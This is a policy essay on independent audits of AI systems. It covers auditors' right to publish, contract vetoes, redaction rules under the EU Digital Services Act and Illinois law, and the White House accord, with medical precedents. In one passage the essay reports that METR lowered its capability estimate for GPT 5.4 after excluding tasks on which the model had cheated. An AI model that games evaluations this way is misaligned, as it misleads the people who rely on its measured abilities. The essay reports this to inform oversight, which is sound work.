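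Separate audit laws in New York City, Illinois and California are already making coordination difficult. A shared identifier would let one audit satisfy several registries without appearing to be several audits. Guha and colleagues advise against creating a powerful new AI agency and say that no existing agency is well placed to conduct AI audits. But keeping a registry takes much less expertise than conducting an audit, so an existing agency could probably do it, although it would need some technical staff to decide whether two versions were the same system.

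They also warn that registration could undermine independent evaluation. One danger of an audit registry is that academics and journalists who test a chatbot without the company's permission would have to announce their plans. The company could then prepare for the test or threaten to sue. The law could exempt people who use only the public version and take no money from the company. METR, though funded by donations, would still have to register any audit that used a company's internal models.

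## Can auditors be guaranteed the right to publish?

A registry can show that an audit's result is overdue, but the auditor may be the only outsider who knows the result. A contract usually determines whether the auditor can reveal it. The contract can give the auditor the right to publish, but ensuring that the auditor uses that right is harder, because the company decides which auditors to hire or give access to next time.

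### A thyroid study that took seven years to appear

Such contracts have a long history in medicine. In the late 1980s Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, compared Synthroid, the leading thyroid drug in the US, with three cheaper versions. Synthroid's maker paid for the study, and Dong signed a contract that barred her from publishing without the company's written consent. By the end of 1990 she had found that patients could use the four products interchangeably.

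Boots, which by then owned Synthroid, spent years attacking the study's quality. In January 1995, when the medical journal *JAMA* was about to print the paper, Boots invoked the contract. The university wouldn't defend Dong in court, so she withdrew the paper. After press coverage and pressure from US regulators, it finally appeared in April 1997 as *Bioequivalence of Generic and Brand-name Levothyroxine Products in the Treatment of Hypothyroidism* (Dong, Hauck and colleagues, 1997). It estimated that switching to the cheaper versions could save Americans $356 million a year.

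Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, was testing deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from the body, with support from its maker, Apotex. She came to suspect that the drug stopped working in some patients. In 1996 Apotex ended the trials and, citing a confidentiality clause, threatened legal action if she disclosed her concerns. She told her patients anyway and published in 1998. Other researchers disputed her findings, and US regulators approved the drug for some patients in 2011. An auditor can also be wrong, but other experts can't check the auditor's findings if the company keeps them private.

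These clauses were common. *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) compared the protocols of 44 Danish trials from 1994 and 1995 with the resulting articles. Forty of the protocols constrained publication. In 22, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the articles mentioned these constraints, so a reader couldn't have known that the sponsor had held a veto.

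In 2001 the members of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors said they wouldn't consider a study if its sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. The University of Toronto and its teaching hospitals barred clauses that would stop researchers from warning patients about risks. US law later made sponsors disclose such restrictions when they post a trial's results.

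*Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry* (Mello, Clarridge and Studdert, 2005) surveyed administrators at 107 US medical schools. More than 85% said they would reject a contract that let the sponsor decide whether to publish. But half would let the sponsor draft the paper, so a sponsor without a veto could still influence how the results were presented.

### What OpenAI's contracts restrict

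OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes some of the terms that the company's outside assessors sign. One excerpt lets assessors use their work in academic publications, but only after OpenAI's "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". The excerpt sets no deadline for OpenAI to reply and doesn't limit the company's reasons for refusing. As worded, this is close to the clause that stopped Dong.

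A company that owns the results may not need a separate veto over publication. Under the same excerpt, the assessor either keeps the right to use its work or gets that right back from OpenAI as a licence, and the approval condition applies in both cases.

Confidentiality can cover more than trade secrets. Another excerpt applies it to the assessor's own work product and to "the terms and conditions of this Agreement". An assessor bound by this clause couldn't tell readers which information it had agreed to withhold, except for the parts of the agreement that OpenAI has since made public.

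Some confidentiality is reasonable, because few developers would give outsiders early access to their models without it. METR (2026) describes protecting developers' information by giving each unreleased model a codename, such as "playful-panda", and letting only the researchers on that evaluation see what the model produces.

The excerpts do set some limits on confidentiality. In one, it ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. By then, the company may have replaced the model several times. The same excerpt exempts academic publications based on the version OpenAI has released to the public. An assessor who finds a flaw in an early version can therefore test for it again after the release and publish that result. If OpenAI never releases the model, the assessor can't use this exemption, even if OpenAI's staff use the model every day.

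None of the excerpts covers what an assessor may publish if OpenAI ends the work early.

### How OpenAI has used its approval

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, which is much narrower than the wording of the clause. Its record with METR mostly fits that description. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, listed what was missing from the public report on GPT-5: some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, and context about an interim report. Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

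The review of METR's report on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, was less clear-cut. METR had examined OpenAI's methods instead of testing the model itself, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a methodology review. METR had recommended that OpenAI give clear criteria for its risk thresholds, and it compared the published paper with an earlier draft to show how OpenAI had responded. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because the company treats unreleased drafts as confidential. METR (2025) disclosed the edit and said its conclusions hadn't changed. But the removed passage was about how OpenAI had responded to criticism, which readers of an audit would want to know.

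These cases all come from published reports. If OpenAI had refused to approve a report, the assessor might have been unable to say so, and outsiders would have no example to count.

Developers' own accounts of their terms can also be hard to interpret. In a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI said that results from testing before release needed its approval and that it had the "final say" over what went into system cards. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI selected four arrangements, ranging from publication without approval to publication by the company after possible redactions. Its terms may have varied by evaluator, but Zhipu preferred not to name the evaluators, so outsiders could not check with them.

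OpenAI's later *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that evaluators disclose the version tested, the budget and the checks they made for misleading results. It illustrates why these details matter with METR's evaluation of GPT 5.4. METR first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about six hours once METR excluded the tasks on which the model had cheated. The guidance applies "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns" and doesn't address who decides whether a report is published.

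### From a veto to a fixed date

Newer agreements give auditors more control. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that METR would publish its risk assessments, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company could not veto the conclusions. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that Anthropic could still require redactions.

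METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what the missing evidence means. METR was uncertain about this, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

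OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, is placing six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of its terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

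Apollo also accepted an unusual rule that it can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. The rule may keep office gossip out of Apollo's reports. But Apollo may be unable to independently confirm an employee's warning about a hidden problem. If OpenAI then declined to attest to it, readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something.

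| What the company can do | Where this rule appears |
|---|---|
| Refuse publication for any reason | Dong's contract; the wording of OpenAI's approval clause |
| Approve the text after checking accuracy and confidentiality | OpenAI's description of its reviews |
| Redact any non-public information, but not block the conclusions | METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic |
| Redact confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Apollo's agreement with OpenAI |
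| Comment and ask for sensitive details to come out, but not delay publication past a fixed date | Many university contracts for medical trials |

The rules differ less than they seem to if the company decides what counts as confidential. Suppose an auditor finds that a chatbot misses strokes in young people, and the company says the miss rate is confidential performance data. The third rule would let the company remove the rate. The fourth might not, but the auditor would have to show that the company's real reason was embarrassment. A contract can avoid this dispute by listing the confidential details before anyone knows the results.

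The company can also limit an audit by narrowing its scope. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated a 2026 security incident involving OpenAI's agents, they had seven questions to answer. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, though the company could redact other non-public information. Readers could therefore see which questions the investigators were allowed to ask.

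### Terms for a right agreed in advance

The company behind the health chatbot, whose audit plan sets a reporting date of 1 June 2027, could sign terms like these before the first test:

1. Either side may announce at any time that the audit exists, who is paying for it and what these terms are.
2. The auditor owns its report and may keep the test results that support it. The company keeps its own data and software.
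3. The auditor sends the company a draft by 1 May. The company has until 22 May to point out factual errors and to request the removal of details on the attached list. If it doesn't reply, the auditor may publish the draft as it stands.
4. The company may not remove or change a conclusion, the number of misses or the pass-or-fail result. It may add a reply to the report.
5. The auditor marks every redaction and may say whether a conclusion depends on it. If the two sides disagree about a redaction, a referee they chose at the start decides by 29 May.
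6. The auditor may publish from 1 June, whatever the result and without further consent.
7. If either side stops the audit early, the auditor may publish the partial results after giving the company 21 days to review them. It may also say who stopped the audit and what reason they gave.
8. If the auditor finds a serious danger to users, it may warn them and the relevant authorities at once.
9. The company pays for the work done, whatever the result, and will not sue over a publication that follows these terms.
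10. These terms continue to apply after the contract ends.

The seventh term, which covers audits stopped early, is easy to forget. In 16 of the 44 Danish protocols, according to Gøtzsche and colleagues, the sponsor could stop the trial at any time for any reason, and none of the articles mentioned this. If the right to publish began only with the final report in June, the chatbot company could cancel the audit in April, after 14 misses in 300 cases, and the right would never take effect. Without the tenth term, the company could similarly end the auditor's rights by ending the contract.

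The third term sets a deadline so that a company can't delay a report by never answering. The fifth sets one for the referee for the same reason.

The eighth term would have helped Olivieri. Applying it to AI requires care, because a public warning about a security flaw could help attackers before the company has fixed it. The auditor could first tell the company and a public authority, then publish the details later.

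### Why an auditor might stay silent

An auditor with all ten terms may still decide not to publish. Suppose the chatbot's auditor earns $100,000 a year in profit from this client and expects five more years of work. If publishing a failure raises the chance that the client leaves by 40 percentage points, the auditor loses $200,000 on average. Other companies may then avoid the auditor too. A reputation for honesty should attract readers, but companies choose their own auditors, and some would prefer a discreet one.

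Auditors may soften their findings more often than they withhold them completely. An auditor who wants to be hired again can publish on time but call a failure "an area for improvement" and mention it late in a long report. No contract term about publication would prevent that, but registering the rule for what counts as a pass would help, because readers could check the number of misses against it.

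Refusing the client's money removes only part of the pressure. METR, which also can't accept donations from employees of frontier companies, still relies on developers for free tokens. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, acknowledged in an earlier post that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Her examples were free access to models and donations from individual employees of AI companies, which METR accepted at the time within limits.

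Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is very hard to achieve, because an evaluator that specialises in unreleased models can't do its work without permission from the few companies that have them.

Other business ties can also matter. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, another of its four assessors, which studies the inner workings of models, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is a good sign of independence, but an assessor that hopes for such an offer has a reason to please the developer.

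Auditors sometimes publish unwelcome findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A commercial firm with one large client would find it harder to publish a similar conclusion.

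### Making silence harder

The simplest change is to replace "may publish" in the sixth term with "must publish". The auditor could then tell an angry client that it had no choice. But the auditor and the client are the only parties to the contract, so they can agree to cancel the duty if both prefer silence. Somebody else has to be able to enforce it. The contract could give that right to a named outsider, such as a consumer group, or the auditor could lodge the report with a repository that will release it on 1 June. An auditor that already has a legal duty to file a registry entry would find it harder to agree privately to stay silent.

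Auditors could also agree to offer every client the same terms, so that a company couldn't get a veto over publication by switching auditors. Most US medical schools did something similar when they refused to let sponsors decide on publication. AI auditors have the beginnings of a shared standard in AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency and was produced by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. However, a company can still hire an auditor that hasn't adopted the standard, unless customers or regulators insist on one that has.

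Auditors could also be required to send every report to a regulator at the same time as the company receives it. An auditor would gain much less by burying a failure that the regulator already knew about. The regulator could also compare the first draft with the published version and ask why a finding had become milder. However, a confidential copy deters an auditor only if somebody is likely to read it. The FDA's files eventually exposed the missing antidepressant trials, but doctors had been prescribing the drugs for years by then.

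OpenAI says it offers compensation to all its assessors, some of whom decline it, and that no payment depends on the results. This protects the fee for the current audit but not the auditor's chance of being hired for the next one. Payment could instead go through a third party. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have frontier AI companies pool their money in an AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum recruiting the first members and providing the initial money. This would make an auditor's income less dependent on a single client. But the fund would need independent people to choose the auditors, or the companies would be choosing them collectively. Even then, each company would still control access to its own models.

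Auditors also need protection from lawsuits. Boots stopped Dong just by threatening to sue, once her university had declined to defend her. Experts at a workshop organised by researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton called for legal protections for outside evaluators of AI, according to Princeton CITP. A statute could void any contract term that stops an auditor from reporting a serious danger, and let courts quickly dismiss suits over accurate reports. It would help most if it also made the losing company pay the auditor's legal costs, since the cost of defending a case could ruin a small firm that would eventually have won.

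## How much of an audit report should be public, and what do laws require?

Even when an auditor has the right to publish its findings, readers may see only part of the report. Almost every law and proposal lets someone remove material before publication. They differ on how much can be removed, who decides, and whether anyone outside the company can check what was removed.

### From a bare pass to the full report

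Suppose the auditor of the health chatbot has finished its tests. Version 4.2 missed 15 of the 500 emergencies, under the limit of 16, so it passed. It missed six of the 30 cases of stroke in people under 40 (20%) and nine of the other 470 cases (about 2%). In its report, the auditor notes that all the cases were in English and that the company refused to let it see any real conversations.

The company then truthfully announces that independent auditors found its chatbot recognised 97% of medical emergencies. But a 35-year-old with a numb arm would want to know about the strokes, and a clinic whose patients mostly write in Spanish would want to know that nobody tested the chatbot in Spanish.

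| What the company releases | What the public learns |
|---|---|
| Bare conclusion | Version 4.2 passed. |
| Its own summary | The chatbot recognised 97% of emergencies. |
| A summary that the auditor attests is fair | The same, plus the main limits: English only, no real conversations, possible weakness on strokes in young people. |
| Redacted report | All of that, plus the methods and the results for each condition, but not the 500 cases. |
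| Full report | Everything, including the cases. |
| Full report to a regulator only | Nothing, unless the regulator acts on it. |

The auditor still has to decide what is important enough to include in an attested summary. It noticed the stroke pattern without planning to test for it, so it might consider the finding too tentative for a one-page document, but a doctor who could see the results for each condition might disagree.

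X, formerly Twitter, could have published a true but misleading summary of its audit under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year, and KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the results of 23 of these audits. X could truthfully have announced that its auditor gave no negative opinion on any single obligation, without mentioning that the auditor's overall opinion was negative because the European Commission had so many open investigations into the company.

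Publishing only the overall opinions would have been little better. Nineteen of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion, although only 6% of the opinions on single obligations were negative, so readers could hardly have told a service with one lapse from one with dozens. Facebook and Instagram also faced many investigations, but their auditors responded by giving no overall opinion.

### The case for a public summary

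Brundage and colleagues would give most readers a summary, arguing that many details of a frontier company's safety and security should stay confidential and that interpreting them takes expertise. On this view, auditors do the most good by seeing everything and publishing conclusions that others can rely on. Financial audits work in much the same way, since investors read the auditor's opinion but not the working papers behind it.

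Their proposal would give the full report to the board, executives and sometimes regulators, and let other employees and government bodies see a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary in a standard form, and the auditor would attest that it is fair. The summary would cover the audit's scope, conclusions and level of assurance, meaning how much confidence the auditor's evidence supports. At the lowest of the four proposed levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, which isn't yet feasible, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

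A standard form would make it harder to leave out an audit's inconvenient limits. The full report would have to list what the auditor didn't examine and why, including any refusal of access, and state any reservations about the conclusions. An auditor would risk its reputation if it attested that the chatbot company's announcement was fair when the announcement mentioned none of these.

If the company and the auditor disagreed about a redaction, they would go to arbitration, or eventually to a body that sets standards for audits. Arbitration is important because the company would otherwise have the final say on what counts as sensitive. But if the auditor accepts a doubtful redaction to keep the client, there is no dispute to arbitrate, and nobody represents the public.

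The attestation has a similar weakness, since it comes from a firm that the company usually pays. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees company auditors. It could have a second auditor repeat the work with the same access to see whether the two reach the same conclusions. No such body exists for AI yet, so readers of a summary would have to trust one firm's word.

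### The case for publishing the report itself

Campaigners for fuller publication want people outside the company and the audit firm to be able to check the work. CDT's *Civil society statement on meaningful transparency of risk assessments* (2024) argues that publishing more lets researchers, journalists and affected people see whether an assessment was more than a "tick box" exercise. They can also see whether it changed the service's design, which a summary of the conclusions would rarely show.

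The history of online platforms partly supports this view. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes how Google and other platforms began publishing voluntary transparency reports in the early 2010s. Each company chose its own measures and categories, often gave favourable statistics without context, and offered no way to verify them. After EU law required audits of these companies, Zornetta could compare the published audits of 19 services, and found significant discrepancies in how the services carried out their transparency duties.

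Readers of the whole report can also question the standard that an auditor used. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises the first round of audits but notes that some disclosed compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. Readers would not have learned this from a summary saying only that a platform "complied".

A company can publish a summary alongside the full audit report, since most people won't read 80 pages about a chatbot. A patient could read the summary, and a stroke specialist could check it against the results in the full report. Longer reports aren't always clearer, though. KPMG found that some auditors explained how they had tested each obligation while others didn't do so consistently, and that three reports never stated an overall opinion, so KPMG had to infer one.

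### What the full reports on Tamiflu changed

The nearest medical equivalent of a full audit report is the clinical study report that a drug company prepares for regulators. In the 2000s governments stockpiled the flu drug Tamiflu (oseltamivir), and Britain alone spent £424 million on it. Part of the case for the drug was a 2003 article by Kaiser and colleagues, which pooled ten trials by the manufacturer, Roche, and found that the drug more than halved hospital admissions among people with flu.

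In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that eight of those ten trials had never appeared in full in a journal. Cochrane, a network of researchers who review medical evidence, had relied on the pooled article and couldn't check it. Roche promised Cochrane its full study reports that year but didn't hand them all over until 2013.

In 2014, Jefferson, Jones and colleagues published their new review in *The BMJ*, based on the study reports of 20 Tamiflu trials instead of journal articles. They found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3 but found no significant effect on hospital admissions. The study reports also contained more information about harms than the articles did. Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012) had already noted that, of the two most cited articles on Tamiflu treatment, one didn't mention serious harms and the other said the drug had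 caused none. The study reports listed three serious harms possibly related to the drug.

The full reports didn't end the argument. Dobson and colleagues (2015), whose work Roche indirectly funded, analysed data on individual patients and did find fewer hospital admissions among those with confirmed flu. But when governments bought the drug, almost nobody outside Roche and the regulators had access to the evidence needed to have this argument.

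Since 2016 the European Medicines Agency has published many clinical study reports. Companies propose redactions, and the agency decides which to accept. In the first year it accepted about a quarter of the redactions that companies proposed on commercial grounds, and about 0.01% of the 1.3 million published pages contained a commercial redaction. Some of the rejected proposals may have been honest mistakes about the rules, but the figures suggest that companies remove far more than they need to when nobody checks, and that an independent reviewer can protect real secrets while publishing nearly everything else.

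### Rejection letters

The FDA has recently gone further and begun to publish the "complete response letters" it sends companies to explain why it won't approve a drug in its present form. For a long time it generally kept these letters confidential, so investors and patients had to rely on whatever the company chose to announce.

In a 2015 article in *The BMJ*, Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, who had access at the FDA to its letters declining to approve drugs, compared 61 of the letters with the companies' announcements. For 11 letters the company issued no press release, and for another 13 the press release gave none of the FDA's reasons. Investors would usually have learned that a drug hadn't been approved, but often not why. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, and only one company mentioned this.

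In July 2025 the FDA published about 200 of these letters, all for products it had since approved. Many of the letters were already available in its approval files. In September it added 89 more, including letters about products it hadn't approved, and said it would release new ones promptly after sending them. The FDA removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information itself. A company can still issue a flattering press release, but reporters can compare it with the letter.

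A regulator can publish an adverse AI audit in this way only if it has the report, and most AI audits never reach one.

### What AI laws require

As of December 2026, no US law in force requires a frontier developer to publish an outside audit of its models' safety. New York City's hiring law requires publication of only a summary of a bias audit. The table compares the main rules that apply, or will soon apply, to large AI developers.

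| | EU Digital Services Act | Illinois | California and New York | EU Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces an outside audit? | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Nobody | Signatories' most capable models, with exceptions | Six companies |
| Who receives the full report? | The company, the European Commission and a national regulator | The company | No audit report | The company; the EU's AI Office gets outside reports if confidentiality terms allow | The company; a board committee reviews it |
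| What must the company publish? | The audit report and its response | A summary and a redacted report | A summary of its own risk assessments | A summary of its own risk report, if needed to assess or reduce risk | Nothing |
| Who redacts? | The company, but regulators see what it removed | The company | The company | The company | Nobody, as publication is optional |
| By when? | Three months after it receives the report | 30 days after it receives the report | When it releases the model | No fixed date | No date |
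| Must a bad result appear? | Yes | Yes | Only in its own summary | Only in its own summary | No |
| Status | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits begin in 2028 | California's in force; New York's takes effect 1 January 2027 | Voluntary; in use since 2025 | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 |

According to DLA Piper (2026), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are very similar to the Illinois law in scope and substance, except that only Illinois requires audits. California requires a large developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer can therefore comply without publishing anything the evaluators wrote.

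Makers of general-purpose AI models can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. They give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, with any outside evaluations that confidentiality agreements allow them to share. This is close to giving a full report only to a regulator, except that a confidentiality agreement can keep an outside evaluator's findings from the regulator too.

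Other states have focused first on auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how to license auditors, while California's SB 813 sets up working groups to draft standards. As described there, neither law requires anyone to publish an audit.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. OpenAI said in September that it supported parts of the bill, the first time it had backed a federal audit mandate, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill had not become law, so it gave the public no right to see audit reports.

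### Negative audits that companies had to publish

The DSA offers the best evidence of what happens when a law makes technology companies publish their audits. Only one of the 23 reports that KPMG compared had a fully positive overall opinion. Companies will therefore publish negative reports if the law requires it.

Auditors also have little room to be vague. Under the text in Prighter's *Article 37 Independent audit*, each report must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", describe the methods, and explain any part that the auditor couldn't examine. EU rules in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024) treat an omission as a kind of misstatement, and auditors should have high, though not absolute, confidence that they haven't missed any misstatements.

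If the opinion isn't positive, the company has a month after receiving the auditor's recommendations to say in writing what it will do about them, and it must justify any it rejects. It publishes this response too.

A published audit can be long and detailed. X (2025) released an 86-page document containing the auditor's report, a statement by X's management, and the procedures, timing and results of the auditor's tests. The cover of X's previous audit, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), is still marked "CONFIDENTIAL".

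The company chooses what to redact from the public report. Prighter's *Article 42 Transparency reporting obligations* lists the permitted grounds as confidential information, serious security weaknesses, public security and harm to users. The company must still send regulators the complete report and its reasons for each removal. This is the most useful safeguard in the EU system because regulators can compare the two versions.

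Albert (2024) says in *DSA risk assessment reports* that the first batch of reports, published in late 2024 with companies' own assessments of their risks, raised questions about redactions, timing and formats. In later guidance, the European Commission said that redactions should be exceptional and visible, for example as blacked-out text, because unmarked deletions hide how much is missing. A company can't claim that a whole risk report is confidential, and an unjustified redaction may break the law.

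Two services, the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had published no audit by December 2025, according to KPMG, but they may not have been late. The rules begin to apply about four months after the Commission designates a service, the first audit is due a year after that, and the company then has three months to publish it. Temu was designated on 31 May 2024, so its deadline would have fallen around the end of 2025, and XNXX's would have fallen in February 2026.

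ChatGPT will soon follow the same timetable. The Commission designated it as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and its extra duties apply by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The first audit should therefore be due around January 2028. The public might not see it until April 2028, and OpenAI may have replaced the underlying models several times by then.

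The audit may also leave out much of what people use ChatGPT for. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say the duties will cover its search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. Whether the duties also cover ordinary chats that don't search the web is unsettled. If they don't, a summary that said only "ChatGPT's audit was positive" would mislead anyone who assumed the audit covered those chats.

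### Illinois lets the developer redact unseen

Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the developer will have to publish the auditor's report "with appropriate redactions", as well as the high-level summary that law firms have emphasised. The auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied with the law and describe any material departures from it. The report must also cover the auditor's methods, the evidence examined, the company's internal controls and any conflicts of interest.

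A developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Avoiding embarrassment is not a permitted reason, so an adverse conclusion should appear. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows.

But Illinois regulators receive the same redacted report as the public. If they ask for access, the developer may still withhold whatever it could redact from the public version. The law exempts any unredacted copies regulators hold from public-records requests, but it doesn't require the developer to send one. A company that blacked out an unflattering paragraph as a trade secret would therefore face no routine check of that claim. The EU's system is stronger on this point, although the public gets the report two months sooner in Illinois.

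An Illinois rule could apply to a misleading summary. It bars a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its own safety framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer announced that its auditor had confirmed its cybersecurity practices but left out a serious failure to test for misuse, the attorney general could argue that the omission made the announcement misleading. Readers could help spot the omission because they would also have the redacted report.

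The audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework, so it doesn't certify that the models are safe. A developer with a weak framework could follow it faithfully and get a good report.

Illinois can let developers meet some of the state's requirements by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated, if the federal rules on incident reporting and outside audits are substantially equivalent or stricter. If Congress required similar audits but let companies keep them private, Illinois officials would have to decide whether the federal rules were substantially equivalent.

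### Six companies agree to hire auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Each agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls work, and create a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

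The accord had no dates at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since promised to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they aim to hold a first board meeting to review compliance. They have set no deadline for finishing the audits.

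None of these commitments requires a company to publish an audit report, or even to say whether it passed the audit. A company could receive a damning report, show it only to its board, and still meet its commitments. The accord thus resembles Brundage and colleagues' proposal to give boards the full report, but it omits the attested summary they propose for everyone else.

Board members who have the full report can still ask questions, demand changes and remove executives, and they may find it harder to ignore a problem once an outsider has described it in writing. But they also have a duty to protect the company, which can make them reluctant to publicise a failure.

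Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. If Congress does so, it could add a duty to publish at little extra cost, because the companies would already have auditors and reports. It would be much better to add this duty before the first audits finish, because afterwards each company will know what it would have to reveal.

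### Which reasons justify holding something back?

The Commission's guidance gives a test for confidential information that would also suit AI audits. To qualify, information must be known to only a limited number of people, its release must be liable to cause serious harm, and the interest in keeping it secret must deserve protection when weighed against the public's interest in reading it. A developer's method for filtering its training data could meet all three conditions. The chatbot's miss rate for strokes in young people would probably fail the third. Few people know it and publishing it could reduce the company's sales, but patients have a stronger claim to it.

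Trade secrets therefore justify redacting specific details but rarely a conclusion. An auditor can write that a company's monitoring missed a fifth of the dangerous requests without explaining how the monitoring works. If a finding makes no sense without the secret, the auditor can paraphrase it, which the Commission allows where absolutely necessary.

Security flaws are a better reason for delay, since attackers could use the details before the company fixes them. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, generally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An AI auditor could use a similar limit, and release its conclusion before the details if that wouldn't point attackers to the method. Without a limit, a company could keep a finding secret by never fixing the flaw.

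Neither the DSA nor the Illinois law requires companies to restore a redacted passage once the danger has passed. Illinois requires developers to keep the redacted text for at least five years, so a later law or court order could still force its disclosure. An auditor could avoid the problem by giving each security redaction an expiry date in the report.

Some details stay dangerous for much longer. Brundage and colleagues note that the questions and answers in a test of biological knowledge may contain information that shouldn't circulate widely. Permanent redaction makes sense here, because no software update can make instructions for growing a virus harmless. Readers would still need to know how many questions the model answered correctly and who judged the answers.

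If test questions leak, a developer could train a model on them. Medicine largely avoids this problem, because publishing a trial report doesn't make the next trial easier to pass. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on an auditor's questions without consent. They also suggest planting distinctive text in the test so an auditor can later detect whether a model was trained on it.

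This justifies keeping questions private while the auditor still uses them, but readers then can't judge whether the questions were fair. As a compromise, the auditor can publish a few examples immediately and the rest when it retires them. The chatbot's auditor drew its 500 cases from a pool of 5,000, so it could publish every case it had used and still have enough for nine more audits. But the company would learn from the published cases what the others were like, so an auditor with a small pool should wait to publish.

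None of these reasons normally justifies silence about whether the audit took place, what it covered and whether the system passed. The hardest exception is a danger that nobody can fix. Suppose an auditor finds that a publicly downloadable model will guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The developer can't recall the copies, so publishing even a one-line conclusion could help an attacker choose that model. The auditor might reasonably tell only the government, and the public registry entry would record that officials are holding the result. Officials should decide whether to withhold the result and review that decision regularly, because a company has an incentive to call an embarrassing report dangerous.

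## Would compulsory publication lead companies to audit less?

A company that must publish every audit can still avoid publishing a bad one by never commissioning it. Suppose the company behind the health chatbot suspects that it misses strokes in young people. If an audit confirms this, the company has to publish the finding, and a patient who is later harmed can use it to show that the company knew. If the company doesn't look, it can truthfully say that it knew of no problem. It could also order an easy test with few young patients, or pay a consultant for an informal "review" that leaves no report. If the rules allowed secrecy, the company might have found the flaw and quietly fixed it. Compulsory publication could therefore leave patients worse off even if every company obeyed the law.

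### A seller that would rather not know

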